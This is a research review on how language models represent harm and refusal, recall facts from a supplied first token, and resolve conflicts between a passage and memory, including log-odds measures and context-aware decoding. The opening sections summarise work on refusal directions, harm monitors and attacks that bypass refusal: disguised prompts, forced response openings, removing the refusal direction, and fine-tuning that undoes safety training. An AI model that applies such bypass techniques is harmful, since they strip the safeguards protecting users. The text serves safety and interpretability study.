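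The second half of that result is weaker than it looks. "No" is the correct answer for a cake, but models also use the word to refuse, so a direction that only promotes refusal words would leave the answer unchanged too. In the slides' harmful example, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". That could be read as a judgement that the request is safe, but promoting refusal words could produce the same change. Replying to a reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a post about the research, the team accepted that the direction may elicit refusal tokens directly, which is a shallower effect than a decision to decline.

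Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated the comparison on 15 models, using prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score that measures only the harmfulness of a prompt should rank these prompts the same way for every model, while one that reflects each model's decision should rank them differently. Their statistic is 0 for a score that measures only harmfulness and reaches 1 only for the refusals themselves. The harm measure of Zhao and colleagues scored 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the response. The probability that the response would begin with a typical refusal word scored 0.45.

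That first-token probability predicted a particular model's behaviour well, but it detected harmful prompts no better than the model's refusals did. On prompts reworded to disguise their nature, it identified 31.4% of the harmful ones, and the refusals identified 32.1% with the same number of false alarms.

The original harm measure, which used activations at the end of the instruction, caught only 23% of the disguised prompts. Even with 4,000 training examples, its AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.75 for a simple classifier that used only the words of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues had described the model's internal assessment of harm as more robust than its decision to refuse. The later results support the distinction between the two but not the claim about robustness. They also leave open whether the assessment contains much information beyond the wording of the prompt.

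Refusal may also draw on only a small part of what a model represents about right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson tracked the open model OLMo-3 through its training in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026). The model's representation of moral content formed before safety training, but its refusal direction was largely new. Removing that direction cut refusals from 25% to zero and barely affected the model's moral judgements. Swapping activations between matched requests showed that refusal depended mainly on a narrow harm signal, while moral judgement used much more of the moral content. The swapping result comes from 42 pairs of requests in one model, and refusal had a broader basis in a Llama model.

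Harm signals can persist while a model is writing a harmful response. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that some attacks weakened the harm signal in the prompt, but that the signal was strong again once the response was under way. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations that detected nearly all harmful continuations, even in models that seldom refused. Both results could simply mean that harmful text is in the model's context by then and its activations represent the subject matter. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, reports that imposing the opening of a response can change a model's behaviour without changing how it represents harm in the prompt. This is partly true by construction, because later tokens cannot alter activations computed earlier.

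Chua and colleagues then trained models to activate the harm and refusal directions together. In a Llama 3.1 model, this lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 43.0% to 9.2%. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered it to 15.7%, but the model then refused 23.9% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 3.5% under the new method. Training on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo the protection.

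### The parallel with knowledge sources

The first few tokens can control the rest of a response without showing how the model assessed the request. A response may begin with "I apologize" because the model's activations represented the request as harmful, because steering made refusal words more likely, or because a researcher inserted the phrase, and the continuation can be much the same in all three cases. Similarly, in a knowledge conflict, a first token such as "Wallace" might determine the rest of the answer without indicating whether it came from the passage or the model's memory.

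The comparison between refusals and factual answers is only an analogy. Developers train a model to refuse, and a few stock phrases serve for many kinds of request. "Wallace" answers one specific question, and the model needs information from the passage or from training to produce it. Harmfulness is something the model assesses and refusal is an action it takes, whereas context and memory are two sources that can contribute to the same answer. The refusal studies therefore can't show how often the first token of a factual answer is misleading evidence of the answer's source. Measuring that requires forcing the openings of answers to factual questions and intervening on the activations behind them.

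## Experiments that supply the first token of a factual answer

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models on questions that each model had answered wrongly from memory. They placed the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's response and let it continue with greedy decoding. This method, called First-Token Cueing, borrows from psychology experiments on people who cannot recall a word they know but often can when given its first sound.

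Suppose a model says that London hosted the 1900 Olympics, but when the researchers start its next response with "Par", it completes the word as "Paris". The model may have learned the fact in training and failed only to begin the answer, or it may have guessed a large city whose name starts with those letters. Much of the paper is about distinguishing these two explanations.

### The procedure and its results

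The models were instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters. The prompt contained no passage. It included five examples and an instruction to give only the exact answer, so the answer normally began at the first token of the response. The English questions came from three standard collections, TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions, and a fourth, MKQA, supplied questions in seven languages.

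The main results exclude questions whose correct answer is a single token, about a tenth of the English questions, because the cue would be the whole answer. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the responses against a list of accepted answers. One of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand and agreed with the grader on 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the grader had rejected a correct response. Nine of those 13 responses were produced with the cue, so the grading probably slightly understates the cue's benefit.

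The cue improved every model's accuracy on every dataset. On the English questions, it corrected from 21.6% of errors in the smallest Gemma model to 48.6% in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It corrected between 40% and 50% of errors in 13 of the 16 models, including the largest. The cue also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, perhaps because it sometimes steered the model away from an equally acceptable name. In Llama-3.1 8B, it corrected 46.3% of the errors and made 5.5% of the correct answers wrong, which raised accuracy from about 62% to 76%.

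More than half of the errors remained in every model. Longer openings corrected some of these, but for Llama-3.1 8B the first token alone corrected more errors than all the longer openings combined. Even supplying the complete answer did not always correct the error, because the model could keep writing. Given "Colorado", it wrote "Colorado River", and given "Cow", it wrote "Cowpox".

The model was also least certain at the first token. Entropy at that token predicted whether the model would answer correctly without the cue, with an AUROC between about 0.6 and 0.85 depending on the model, although entropy also rises when probability is split across spellings of one answer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the first token of a multi-token fact took more layers to become the top-ranked prediction than the tokens after it. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) had already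 tested the effect of supplying the first token, in small models trained to find paths through graphs, where the first step is the difficult one.

The cue's success rate depended on how highly the model had ranked the correct token without the cue. The figures below are averages over the 16 models.

| Rank of the correct first token | Errors corrected by the cue | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
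| First | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| 2nd to 5th | 65.5% | 21.6% |
| 6th to 50th | 50.7% | 30.0% |
| 51st to 1,000th | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| Below 1,000th | 30.3% | 13.6% |

In the top row, the model had already chosen the correct first token and went wrong later, for example by writing "Charles Dickens" instead of "Charles Darwin". The cue changes nothing in these cases, so it should have corrected none of the errors rather than 5.5%. Sok and colleagues computed the rankings in a separate run that did not always reproduce the original first token, which probably explains some of the discrepancy. More surprisingly, the cue corrected almost a third of the errors in the bottom row, where the model had ranked the correct token below a thousand others.

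In MKQA, the gains were smaller in most of the languages with non-Latin scripts. Gemma 3 27B gained 20.1 percentage points in English, 12.4 in Korean and 6.6 in Russian. In these scripts the first token is often a single character, and a single Russian letter leaves many more possible answers than a Korean character. The gain in English also grew with the number of characters in the cue. At least part of the gain therefore comes from what the cue reveals about the answer.

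### Does the cue give the answer away?

Several controls show that only the correct token raises accuracy. A random first token lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average, and the most probable wrong token lowered it by 7 to 15 points in two Llama models. The phrase "Given the question, my answer is:" made almost no difference in the one model tested. But a person who didn't know the answer would also guess better with the correct first letters than with wrong ones, so these controls don't rule out that the models are guessing.

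Sok and colleagues also checked whether the cue helped more when its token began fewer of the dataset's answers. They used questions whose correct first token was outside the top tokens that together held 95% of the model's probability, and compared the cue with the best result from any of those top tokens. For Llama-3.1 8B, the cue's advantage was 8.4 points when its token began only one answer and 15.8 points when two to five answers shared it. If the model were only guessing from the letters, the advantage should have been larger for the unique tokens.

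The question also narrows the possible answers, which weakens this comparison. Several answers in a dataset may begin with "Par", but few of them are cities that have hosted the Olympics.

### The crossed-cue control

A better test compares the correct first token with a wrong one that superficially fits the question equally well. Sok and colleagues again used questions for which the correct first token was not among those the model considered probable. They paired questions from the same dataset whose answers were of the same type, such as two people or two places. They ran each question once with its own correct first token and once with its partner's.

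If the Olympics question were paired with one whose answer is Lisbon, the model would have to continue both "Par" and "Lis" for each question, so each token would be correct for one question and wrong for the other. The pairing matters because some tokens have an obvious continuation whatever the question is. "Leon", for example, tends to become "Leonardo", so the model's confidence in that completion is not evidence of whether Leonardo is the answer.

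When pairing the openings, the researchers also considered how probable each one was before they forced it. In the main comparison, the probabilities of the correct and wrong openings differed by a factor of at most about 2.7. They then recorded whether the model's answer changed and computed the average entropy of each continuation, where lower entropy means greater confidence.

| Model | Answer changed after correct cue | Answer changed after wrong cue | Correct cue continued more confidently |
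|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 74% | 78% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 60% | 63% | 65.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 83% | 89% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80% | 83% | 60.0% |

The first two columns measure compliance with the opening. The wrong cue changed slightly more answers than the correct one, so Llama-3.1 8B did not resist openings that conflicted with what it had learned. When the response starts with "Lis", the model usually gives an answer that fits, and most answers that followed a wrong cue were of the right type. Completing "Par" as "Paris" therefore does not by itself show that the model had learned anything about the 1900 Olympics.

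The last column shows that the models sometimes recognise the correct opening. If the cue supplied only letters, the model would continue the correct opening more confidently about half the time. Llama-3.1 8B did so on 66.7% of 2,332 questions, so chance is not a plausible explanation, but the effect is modest. A model that recognised the correct opening on a third of the questions and guessed on the rest would get the same score. To match Gemma's 60%, a model would need to recognise the correct opening on only a fifth of the questions.

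Lower entropy might also reflect a loose association. If a question mentions the Seine, a model can continue "Paris" more easily than "Lisbon" even if it never learned who hosted the Games. Matching the probabilities of the first tokens removes only part of this advantage. The researchers repeated the test on Llama-3.1 8B with narrower answer types, for example by pairing cities only with cities. The share of pairs that favoured the correct cues fell from 72.2% to 68.8%, so broad differences in type explain little of the effect.

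The model's confidence was much less useful for finding the correct opening. In another test on Llama-3.1 8B, Sok and colleagues forced 36 openings for each question, one for every letter and digit. At least one of the answers was correct for 64.2% of the questions, but choosing among them by the model's probabilities raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%. When the model's own first character was wrong, the model was more confident continuing from the correct character than from the median alternative in 82.7% of cases, but it was more confident than when continuing from its own choice in only 39.9%.

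### Recall failures and missing knowledge

A recall failure is an error on a fact that the model has stored but does not produce. The idea predates First-Token Cueing. *Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?* (2023) identified such failures by asking a related question and then repeating the original one. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model's own rare correct answers, which made them reliable under greedy decoding. If a model sometimes produces the correct answer, a wrong greedy answer is weak evidence that it never learned the fact.

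Sok and colleagues looked for the same kind of evidence by having the model reason step by step 16 times without a cue. For Llama-3.1 8B, at least one attempt was correct for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 62% and 47%. This overlap would be expected if both methods retrieve stored facts, but guessing could also produce it, because a question with few plausible answers is easier to guess with either 16 attempts or the first token.

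The paper attributes this test of stored knowledge to Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, but they measured storage differently. They gave a model the text of a Wikipedia article up to the point where a fact appeared, and had it complete the statement or answer a question about the fact. They turned reasoning off for this step, since a model can work out an answer it has not stored. They counted a fact as stored if more than half of the gradable responses to either task were correct.

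A fact counted as known only if the model correctly answered all four ordinary questions about it, two of which reversed the fact's direction. For example, a model might correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third by this strict standard. When the correct answer appeared among multiple-choice options, however, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognise answers that they often failed to produce.

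This makes it plausible that many of the errors in First-Token Cueing are recall failures, although Calderon and colleagues tested different models and questions. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026), a different paper with the same main title, provides more direct evidence. Ruscio and Thompson found questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt format and wrongly with another, which showed that the model could produce the answer. They then copied late-layer activations from the successful run into the failed one. This restored the correct first token in 56% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 12% when the activations came from a different question. Each model had only 18 to 45 such pairs of runs.

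Ruscio and Thompson also tested how often a correct first token leads to a correct answer. In eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they edited the final activations so that the correct first token received as much support as it typically does in successful answers. The model then wrote that token in 83% to 92% of failures, but its full answer was correct in only 30% to 38%. Even if all of those correct answers began with the restored token, fewer than half of the answers that began with it were correct. This is consistent with the results of Sok and colleagues, though the emphasis differs. Both papers found that a correct start is enough to fix a large minority of errors, but not most of them.

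### Branching over first tokens

First-Token Cueing requires the researcher to know the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) tried alternative first tokens without knowing the answer. They took the ten most probable first tokens, continued each one greedily, and preferred the answer whose tokens had the largest probability margin over the next most probable tokens.

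When asked whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, Google's PaLM-2 Large answered "odd" under greedy decoding. When it started with its fourth-ranked first token instead, it wrote "1964, an even year", which is correct. Branching on the first token raised accuracy on questions of this kind from 57% to 95%. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, greedy decoding scored 34.8%, a majority vote over ten ordinary samples scored 40.6%, and branching scored 63.2%. Ordinary sampling did worse than branching because the model's strong tendency to answer at once left little variety in its first tokens.

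Kim and No found that the opening had almost no effect on GSM8K in an instruction-tuned Gemma model. This probably differs from the PaLM-2 result because PaLM-2 had not been tuned to follow instructions, so a different first token could determine whether it reasoned at all. An instruction-tuned model tends to write out its reasoning whichever word it starts with.

This also helps explain why confidence was a better guide for Wang and Zhou than in the search over 36 characters. Once "1964" is in the text, "even" follows from it, so the model's confidence is justified. A short factual answer has no such intermediate step, so confidence in its later tokens may show only that a name is easy to complete.

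### The missing conflict experiment

The prompts in First-Token Cueing contain no passage that contradicts the model's memory. The errors it corrects are therefore failures to access memory, and they do not show whether a model would follow its memory or a document when the two disagree.

A conflict experiment would give the model a passage that credits *The Origin of Species* to Alfred Russel Wallace. A researcher would force the answer to begin with "Charles", the first token of the parametric answer, in one run and with "Alfred", the first token of the contextual answer, in another. Repeating both runs without the passage would show how much the passage changes each continuation. Another run with a name from neither source, such as "Thomas", would show how readily the model completes any opening it receives.

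If the model still confidently continued "Charles" with "Darwin", the parametric answer would have remained available despite the passage. If the model became less confident or chose another surname, the passage would have interfered with more than the choice of first token. A confident "Russel Wallace" after "Alfred" would be harder to interpret, because the model could have copied the name from the passage or remembered it from training. An invented author would make this result easier to interpret, because the model could not have seen the name in training.

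No published study appears to force the first token of each source's answer in this way. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) comes closest. It separates cases in which the passage is the only active source from cases in which the parametric answer is active too. Models mostly follow the passage in the first case and show a bias towards confirming the parametric answer in the second. Shih and colleagues intervene on a conflict directly, but they do so by exchanging activations between confident and tentative versions of a claim, without changing the tokens.

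The forced opening would also have to be short. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) measured the probability that three models assigned to the continuation of a text, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. The documents changed this probability less when the opening was 128 tokens long than when it was 32. With a long enough opening, the passage might have no effect simply because the opening already determines what comes next.

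Even a well-designed experiment of this kind would not show which source produced the model's own first token, because the researcher's token replaces it. Llama-3.1 8B changed its answer after a wrong cue 78% of the time, so completing "Alfred" with "Russel Wallace" would be weak evidence that it would have started with "Alfred" on its own. To study how the model chooses its first token, a researcher has to compare the probabilities of "Charles" and "Alfred" before forcing either one.

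## Reading the source from next-token probabilities when context and memory disagree

A researcher can study how a model chooses between "Charles" and "Alfred" without forcing either, by comparing their probabilities just before the model writes one. The comparison takes place at the distinguishing token, and the researcher makes it twice, once with the passage in the prompt and once without. Each time, the measure is

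log-odds = ln(P(context answer) ÷ P(memory answer)).

The numbers below are invented. They describe a model asked what colour grass is, with and without a passage stating that grass is purple.

| Prompt | P("green") | P("purple") | Log-odds of "purple" against "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the passage | 0.80 | 0.001 | −6.68 |
| With the passage | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Without the passage, "green" is 800 times as probable as "purple", but with it, "purple" is nearly twice as probable as "green". The final log-odds are therefore positive, in favor of the context answer, "purple". The log-odds shift of 7.29 measures the passage's influence and is equivalent to multiplying the odds of "purple" over "green" by nearly 1,500.

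Recording only the answers can miss such an influence. If a weaker passage had raised the log-odds of "purple" by 5, to −1.68, the model would still have written "green", even though the odds of "purple" had risen almost 150-fold.

The shift does not show how the passage had its effect. *Memory vs. Context?* tested 31 open models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. When the researchers changed "is" to "is not", the share of prompts on which the largest Pythia model favoured the city named in the prompt fell by 42 percentage points, but the share for the smallest Pythia model hardly changed. The smallest model was apparently influenced more by the city's name appearing in the prompt than by what the sentence said about it.

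Most conflict studies count answers instead of measuring probabilities, partly because many commercial models do not expose the probabilities. In *Memory vs. Context?*, the two methods gave closely matching rates for memory answers (correlation 0.98). The correlation for context answers was only 0.73, mainly because the models sometimes wrote a third answer, which comparing the probabilities of two candidate answers cannot detect.

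### Why the early conflict tests disagreed

Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models often kept their original answer after the passage had changed. A model trained on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news articles up to 75%. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* summarises the result as 47%, but the rate varied widely with the questions. For one model, the memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions from its own training set and 1.5% on new questions whose answers were not in that set. Much of the "memory" in this experiment therefore came from recent training on the same or similar questions.

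Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names made the passages too easy to reject. In their example, a text says that London, "USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT still answers "Washington D.C." So they had ChatGPT write new passages supporting the false answers. One says that Néma is the capital of France and cites the French government's website. The models that had resisted the edited passages mostly accepted the generated ones.

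The usual explanation is that the generated passages were more coherent. But they also contained invented evidence, such as the government website, so the experiment does not separate the effect of coherence from that of the added evidence.

Xie and colleagues then varied how many passages supported each answer. The table gives the memorization ratio for questions about well-known and obscure entities. Here, that ratio is the share of memory answers among all answers that matched either the memory answer or the competing one.

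| Passages for memory answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

The paper describes the results with one passage on each side as a strong confirmation bias, meaning a preference for evidence that agrees with the model's memory. That description fits GPT-4 better than ChatGPT. A supporting passage raised ChatGPT's rate of choosing the memory answer from 3.7% to 43.0%, but picking one of the two passages at random would give 50%. When a passage states the memory answer, the model can copy it from the prompt, so these rows do not isolate the contribution of the weights.

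The order of the passages also mattered. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had a memorization ratio of 33.3% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 82.8% when that passage came second. A preference for the passage nearer the question would explain this difference even if memory played no part.

### Task, familiarity and plausibility

*Three Regimes* repeated the basic test on five newer commercial and open models, with one-sentence passages such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter". When the sentence preceded the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first answered the question without a passage, then received the conflicting sentence and the same question in the next message, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

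The paper attributes the drop to the model's earlier commitment to an answer. But the second message also began with "New source disagrees", an explicit warning of conflict that the first version lacked. This design can't show how much of the drop came from each change.

In the two-message version, models accepted the false answer less often when the question concerned a familiar subject, measured by Wikipedia page views. GPT-5.5 accepted it on 94.6% of the least-viewed subjects and 71.0% of the most-viewed, and Llama 4 Maverick on 84.6% and 53.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate barely changed. One likely reason for the pattern is that the models knew less about obscure subjects. Without any passage, they answered only 40% to 62% of all the questions correctly.

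The instruction had the largest effect. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed it essentially every time. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time and Claude 8%, but DeepSeek V3 still followed it 71% of the time. GPT-5.5 evidently had access to both answers, and the instruction determined which one it wrote.

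Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found in *Task Matters* that such instructions work less well on harder tasks. They first identified beliefs that a model expressed consistently across several wordings, then gave it passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One belief concerned the cause of the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible contradiction might attribute them to the planet's gravity, and an absurd one attributed them to a dance party.

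When the task was to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 chose the right option 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it absurdly and 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly. There were four options, so 33.7% is not far above the 25% expected by chance. When the task was to answer from the passage alone, GPT-5.2 did about 31 points worse with an absurd passage than with one that matched its beliefs.

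That last result seems to conflict with *Three Regimes*, where the model followed the document almost perfectly, but the tasks differed. In *Three Regimes* the model only had to repeat a name from a one-sentence document, whereas Sun and colleagues asked for an explanation and a choice that could require inference. When they asked models to copy a sentence from the passage, contradictions made little difference, as in *Three Regimes*. Memory seems to interfere more when the model has to work with the information than when it can copy it.

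Repeating a claim also makes a model more likely to follow it. In *Memory vs. Context?*, stating the false capital twice instead of once raised the share of context answers to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a whole passage could help as much as adding an explanation on tasks that required the context. It also did less harm than adding an explanation on tasks that required memory.

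### Whether a model has a preferred source

Small changes in a prompt's wording can reverse a model's preference for context or memory. *Memory vs. Context?* kept the false statement the same and changed only how the prompt asked for the capital. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model favoured the memorized capital on 0.0% of prompts that ended like "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and on 95.0% of those that ended like "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The difference also exceeded 80 percentage points in several other models, but was at most 16 in the older GPT-2 family.

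These tests used raw text without chat formatting, even for models trained for conversation, so the swings may be smaller in ordinary use. They still show that the same model can appear to follow only the context with one prompt format and only its memory with another.

Irrelevant text can also have large effects. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of context answers from 29% to 93% in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, but lowered it by 39 percentage points in a Ministral model. The effect of post-training also differed between model families. On average, it made Qwen3 models less likely to give memory answers and the instruction-tuned Ministral models more likely to.

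A coherent passage supporting the false answer raised the share of context answers in all 31 models, and larger models tended to give more memory answers. Models also differ on the same questions and prompts. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models the same false documents, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their memory answers more often than the other three. It is reasonable to say that one model follows context more than another on a given test, but the evidence does not support a general preference that would predict the source of an answer to a new question in a new format. Experiments on stated authority support the same conclusion.

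The log-odds help to explain this variability. They are the sum of a starting gap, which varies with how well the model knows the fact, and a shift, which varies with the passage and the prompt. The answer changes when the sum crosses zero, so when the sum is near zero, a small change in either term can alter the answer.

### Where the reading fails

The log-odds cannot show which source the model used when context and memory give the same answer. If the passage also says that grass is green, there is no second candidate to compare with "green".

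The log-odds between the two sources' answers also have a sign when the model gives a third answer, even though it has chosen neither. Longpre and colleagues gave a model a passage in which "El Pollo Loco" meant "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", and the model answered "the oiled bird". Third answers can be common in newer models too. DeepSeek V3 gave neither of the expected answers 25.5% of the time in the two-message test of *Three Regimes*. Some of these may be scoring errors, since a rule that looks for exact names can miss a correct answer in another form.

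The measure also depends on the model's memory answer being stable. To check this, Xie and colleagues asked the model a question, had it write out the background to its answer, and then asked the question again with that background as evidence. The answer should have stayed the same, but it changed in 3.9% of cases for GPT-4 and 16.6% for the 33-billion-parameter Vicuna model. They removed those questions, on which the model may have been undecided.

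A model may have no memory of the fact being tested. *Memory vs. Context?* found that, without a passage, the smaller Pythia models and all the GPT-2 models could not name the author of any book in the test. They almost never gave memory answers under conflict because they lacked the knowledge, so this result doesn't show how they would weigh a fact they knew against the passage.

Adding any passage changes more than the facts in the prompt, which also complicates comparisons between prompts with and without a passage. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT a single irrelevant passage before questions that it could answer from memory. It chose the memory answer only 9.8% of the time and "uncertain" 72.0% of the time. Part of a measured shift may therefore come from the presence of a passage, regardless of its content. An irrelevant passage of the same length, or a passage that differs only in the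 disputed name, would be a better baseline than a prompt with no passage.

### Common tokens and rare ones

A model may also favour one candidate because its first token is common in ordinary text. *The Direction of Ignorance* found a single direction in the output layer of language models that closely reproduces the unigram distribution, which is how often each token appears in the training text regardless of what precedes it. The model's probability for a token is then approximately proportional to

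(token frequency)^λ × (fit with the preceding text).

The exponent λ measures how much the model relies on general frequency at that point, with zero meaning that frequency has no influence. The researchers found that λ started high and fell as coherent text accumulated. It stayed high when they shuffled the words and jumped back up when they switched to an unrelated article midway, so the fall reflected useful information in the text, not just its length.

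In a conflict test, frequency contributes λ times the logarithm of the ratio between the frequencies of the two answers' first tokens to the log-odds. Suppose the memory answer begins with a token 100 times as common as the one that begins the context answer. With λ at 0.5, frequency alone moves the log-odds by 2.3 towards the memory answer. If a passage makes the text more predictable and lowers λ to 0.2, that contribution falls to 0.9, so the log-odds would move by 1.4 towards the context answer even if the passage contained no evidence for it.

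The numbers in this example are invented, and the application to conflicts is an inference from the formula. The size of the effect in practice is uncertain, but a researcher can control for it by choosing pairs of answers whose tokens are about equally common, or by swapping the roles of the two answers across questions so that the bias cancels.

### Decoding methods that compare the two distributions

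The same comparison can be used to change the model's output. Context-aware decoding, or CAD, computes the next-token distribution with and without the passage and boosts the tokens that the passage made more probable. In the notation of Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, each token receives the score

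log P(with passage) + α × [log P(with passage) − log P(without passage)].

The constant α sets the strength of the boost. For two candidates, the new log-odds equal the log-odds with the passage plus α times the shift. In the grass example with α = 1, the log-odds rise from 0.61 to 7.90, and "purple" becomes almost certain to be chosen over "green".

CAD can also change which answer the model outputs. With α = 1, the context answer wins whenever the passage closes more than half of the original log-odds gap. Since the gap in the example was 6.68, "purple" would win as long as its log-odds with the passage were above −3.34. CAD could therefore output "purple" even if the model still assigned "green" 28 times the probability after reading the passage.

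CAD uses the distribution without the passage to represent memory. That distribution also reflects guesses, habits of wording and token frequency, and CAD subtracts all of them. It can therefore make predictions worse when context and memory don't conflict. Suppose a passage about an emerald-green lawn raises the probability of "green" from 0.80 to 0.95 and of "emerald" from 0.0001 to 0.03. CAD gives "emerald" the higher score because its probability has risen 300-fold.

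Yuan and colleagues observed such losses on ordinary questions, where the passage often agrees with the model. On Natural Questions, CAD lowered the exact-match accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model from 46.0% to 38.9%, raised an OPT model's from 19.7% to 29.2%, and left Llama 2 13B's almost unchanged. Their method treats a token as a sign of conflict if its surprisal with the passage is far from the entropy of the model's distribution without the passage. With the settings they used, only those tokens receive the CAD boost, and the rest keep their ordinary score. Each of the three models was then 0.6 to 2.8 points more accurate than with the better of ordinary decoding and CAD.

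Detecting a conflict does not reveal which source is right. AdaCAD, a later method, sets α to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a symmetric measure of how different they are. It therefore boosts the context most when the two disagree most, whether the passage or the model is wrong.

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, tested this with a set of questions called GRACE. They kept each question the same and changed the facts supplied with it, which could be correct, incomplete, wrong or a mixture of correct and wrong. When Llama 3.1 8B received wrong facts, AdaCAD's average weight was 0.375 if the model could answer correctly on its own and 0.367 if it could not, so the weight was not a useful sign of whether the model's memory was reliable.

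The boost did the most harm in the 267 cases where the model had the right answer in memory and the supplied facts were wrong. Ordinary prompting gave a wrong answer 19.9% of the time, CAD 47.9% and AdaCAD 69.7%. All three were right only 11% to 13% of the time, so with ordinary prompting the model mostly abstained, and the boost turned many of those abstentions into errors. But when the supplied facts were correct, AdaCAD had the best score of any method tested.

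### Keeping both answers

Conflict tests usually require one answer and classify it as coming from context or memory. Someone who has supplied a faulty document may find it more useful to learn that the document disagrees with the model's memory. Luo and colleagues measured how often models mentioned such conflicts. They used questions that all five models could usually answer correctly, added a document that supported a wrong option, and asked for a short justification followed by the letter of the chosen option. Only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict.

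Models that flagged a problem with the document usually kept the answer from memory, but some flagged it and then chose the document's answer anyway. The final letter of such a response would count as context, although the response also contained evidence of what the model remembered. In a second experiment with realistic writing tasks, models flagged nearly all the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which readers are also least likely to question.

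Asking for both answers does not fully solve the problem. Sun and colleagues gave models two contradictory passages and expected them to report both positions. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the passage that contradicted its belief was plausible and 66.6 when it was absurd, slightly below a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Pham Van and Tran make a more general argument against using a fixed rule to choose between context and memory. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention scores zero. If the context is right in a share π of cases, a system that always follows it scores 2π − 1 on average, which is 0.8 when π is 0.9 and −0.8 when π is 0.1. A system that always follows memory does badly when its memory is poor and the documents are good. No fixed rule is best in every setting, because the right choice depends on how reliable the documents are.

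They therefore treat the choice between sources as a problem of probability. The log-odds that the context is right and the model wrong are the sum of a prior, which reflects how reliable each source tends to be in conflicts, and the evidence in the particular case. The log-odds of "purple" against "green" instead measure which word the model is more likely to write, and it can be very likely to write a word even when there is little reason to trust that word.

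The system first has the model state relevant facts from memory in six separate runs, and a small trained network estimates how reliable each fact is. The model then reports the relevant information in the context, the relevant information in its memory, and how the two relate. A final classifier assigns a probability to each candidate answer, adjusts the probabilities of candidates from the context using the user's estimate of π, and selects an answer only if its probability exceeds one half.

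The adjustment takes the log-odds of the user's π, subtracts the log-odds of the default π, and adds the difference to the classifier's log-odds. The default π is 0.25 because a quarter of the contexts in the classifier's training data were fully correct. If the classifier gives a context answer a probability of 0.40 and the user sets π to 0.75, the probability rises to 0.86. The system would then give, with some confidence, an answer it would otherwise have withheld, although neither the document nor the model has changed.

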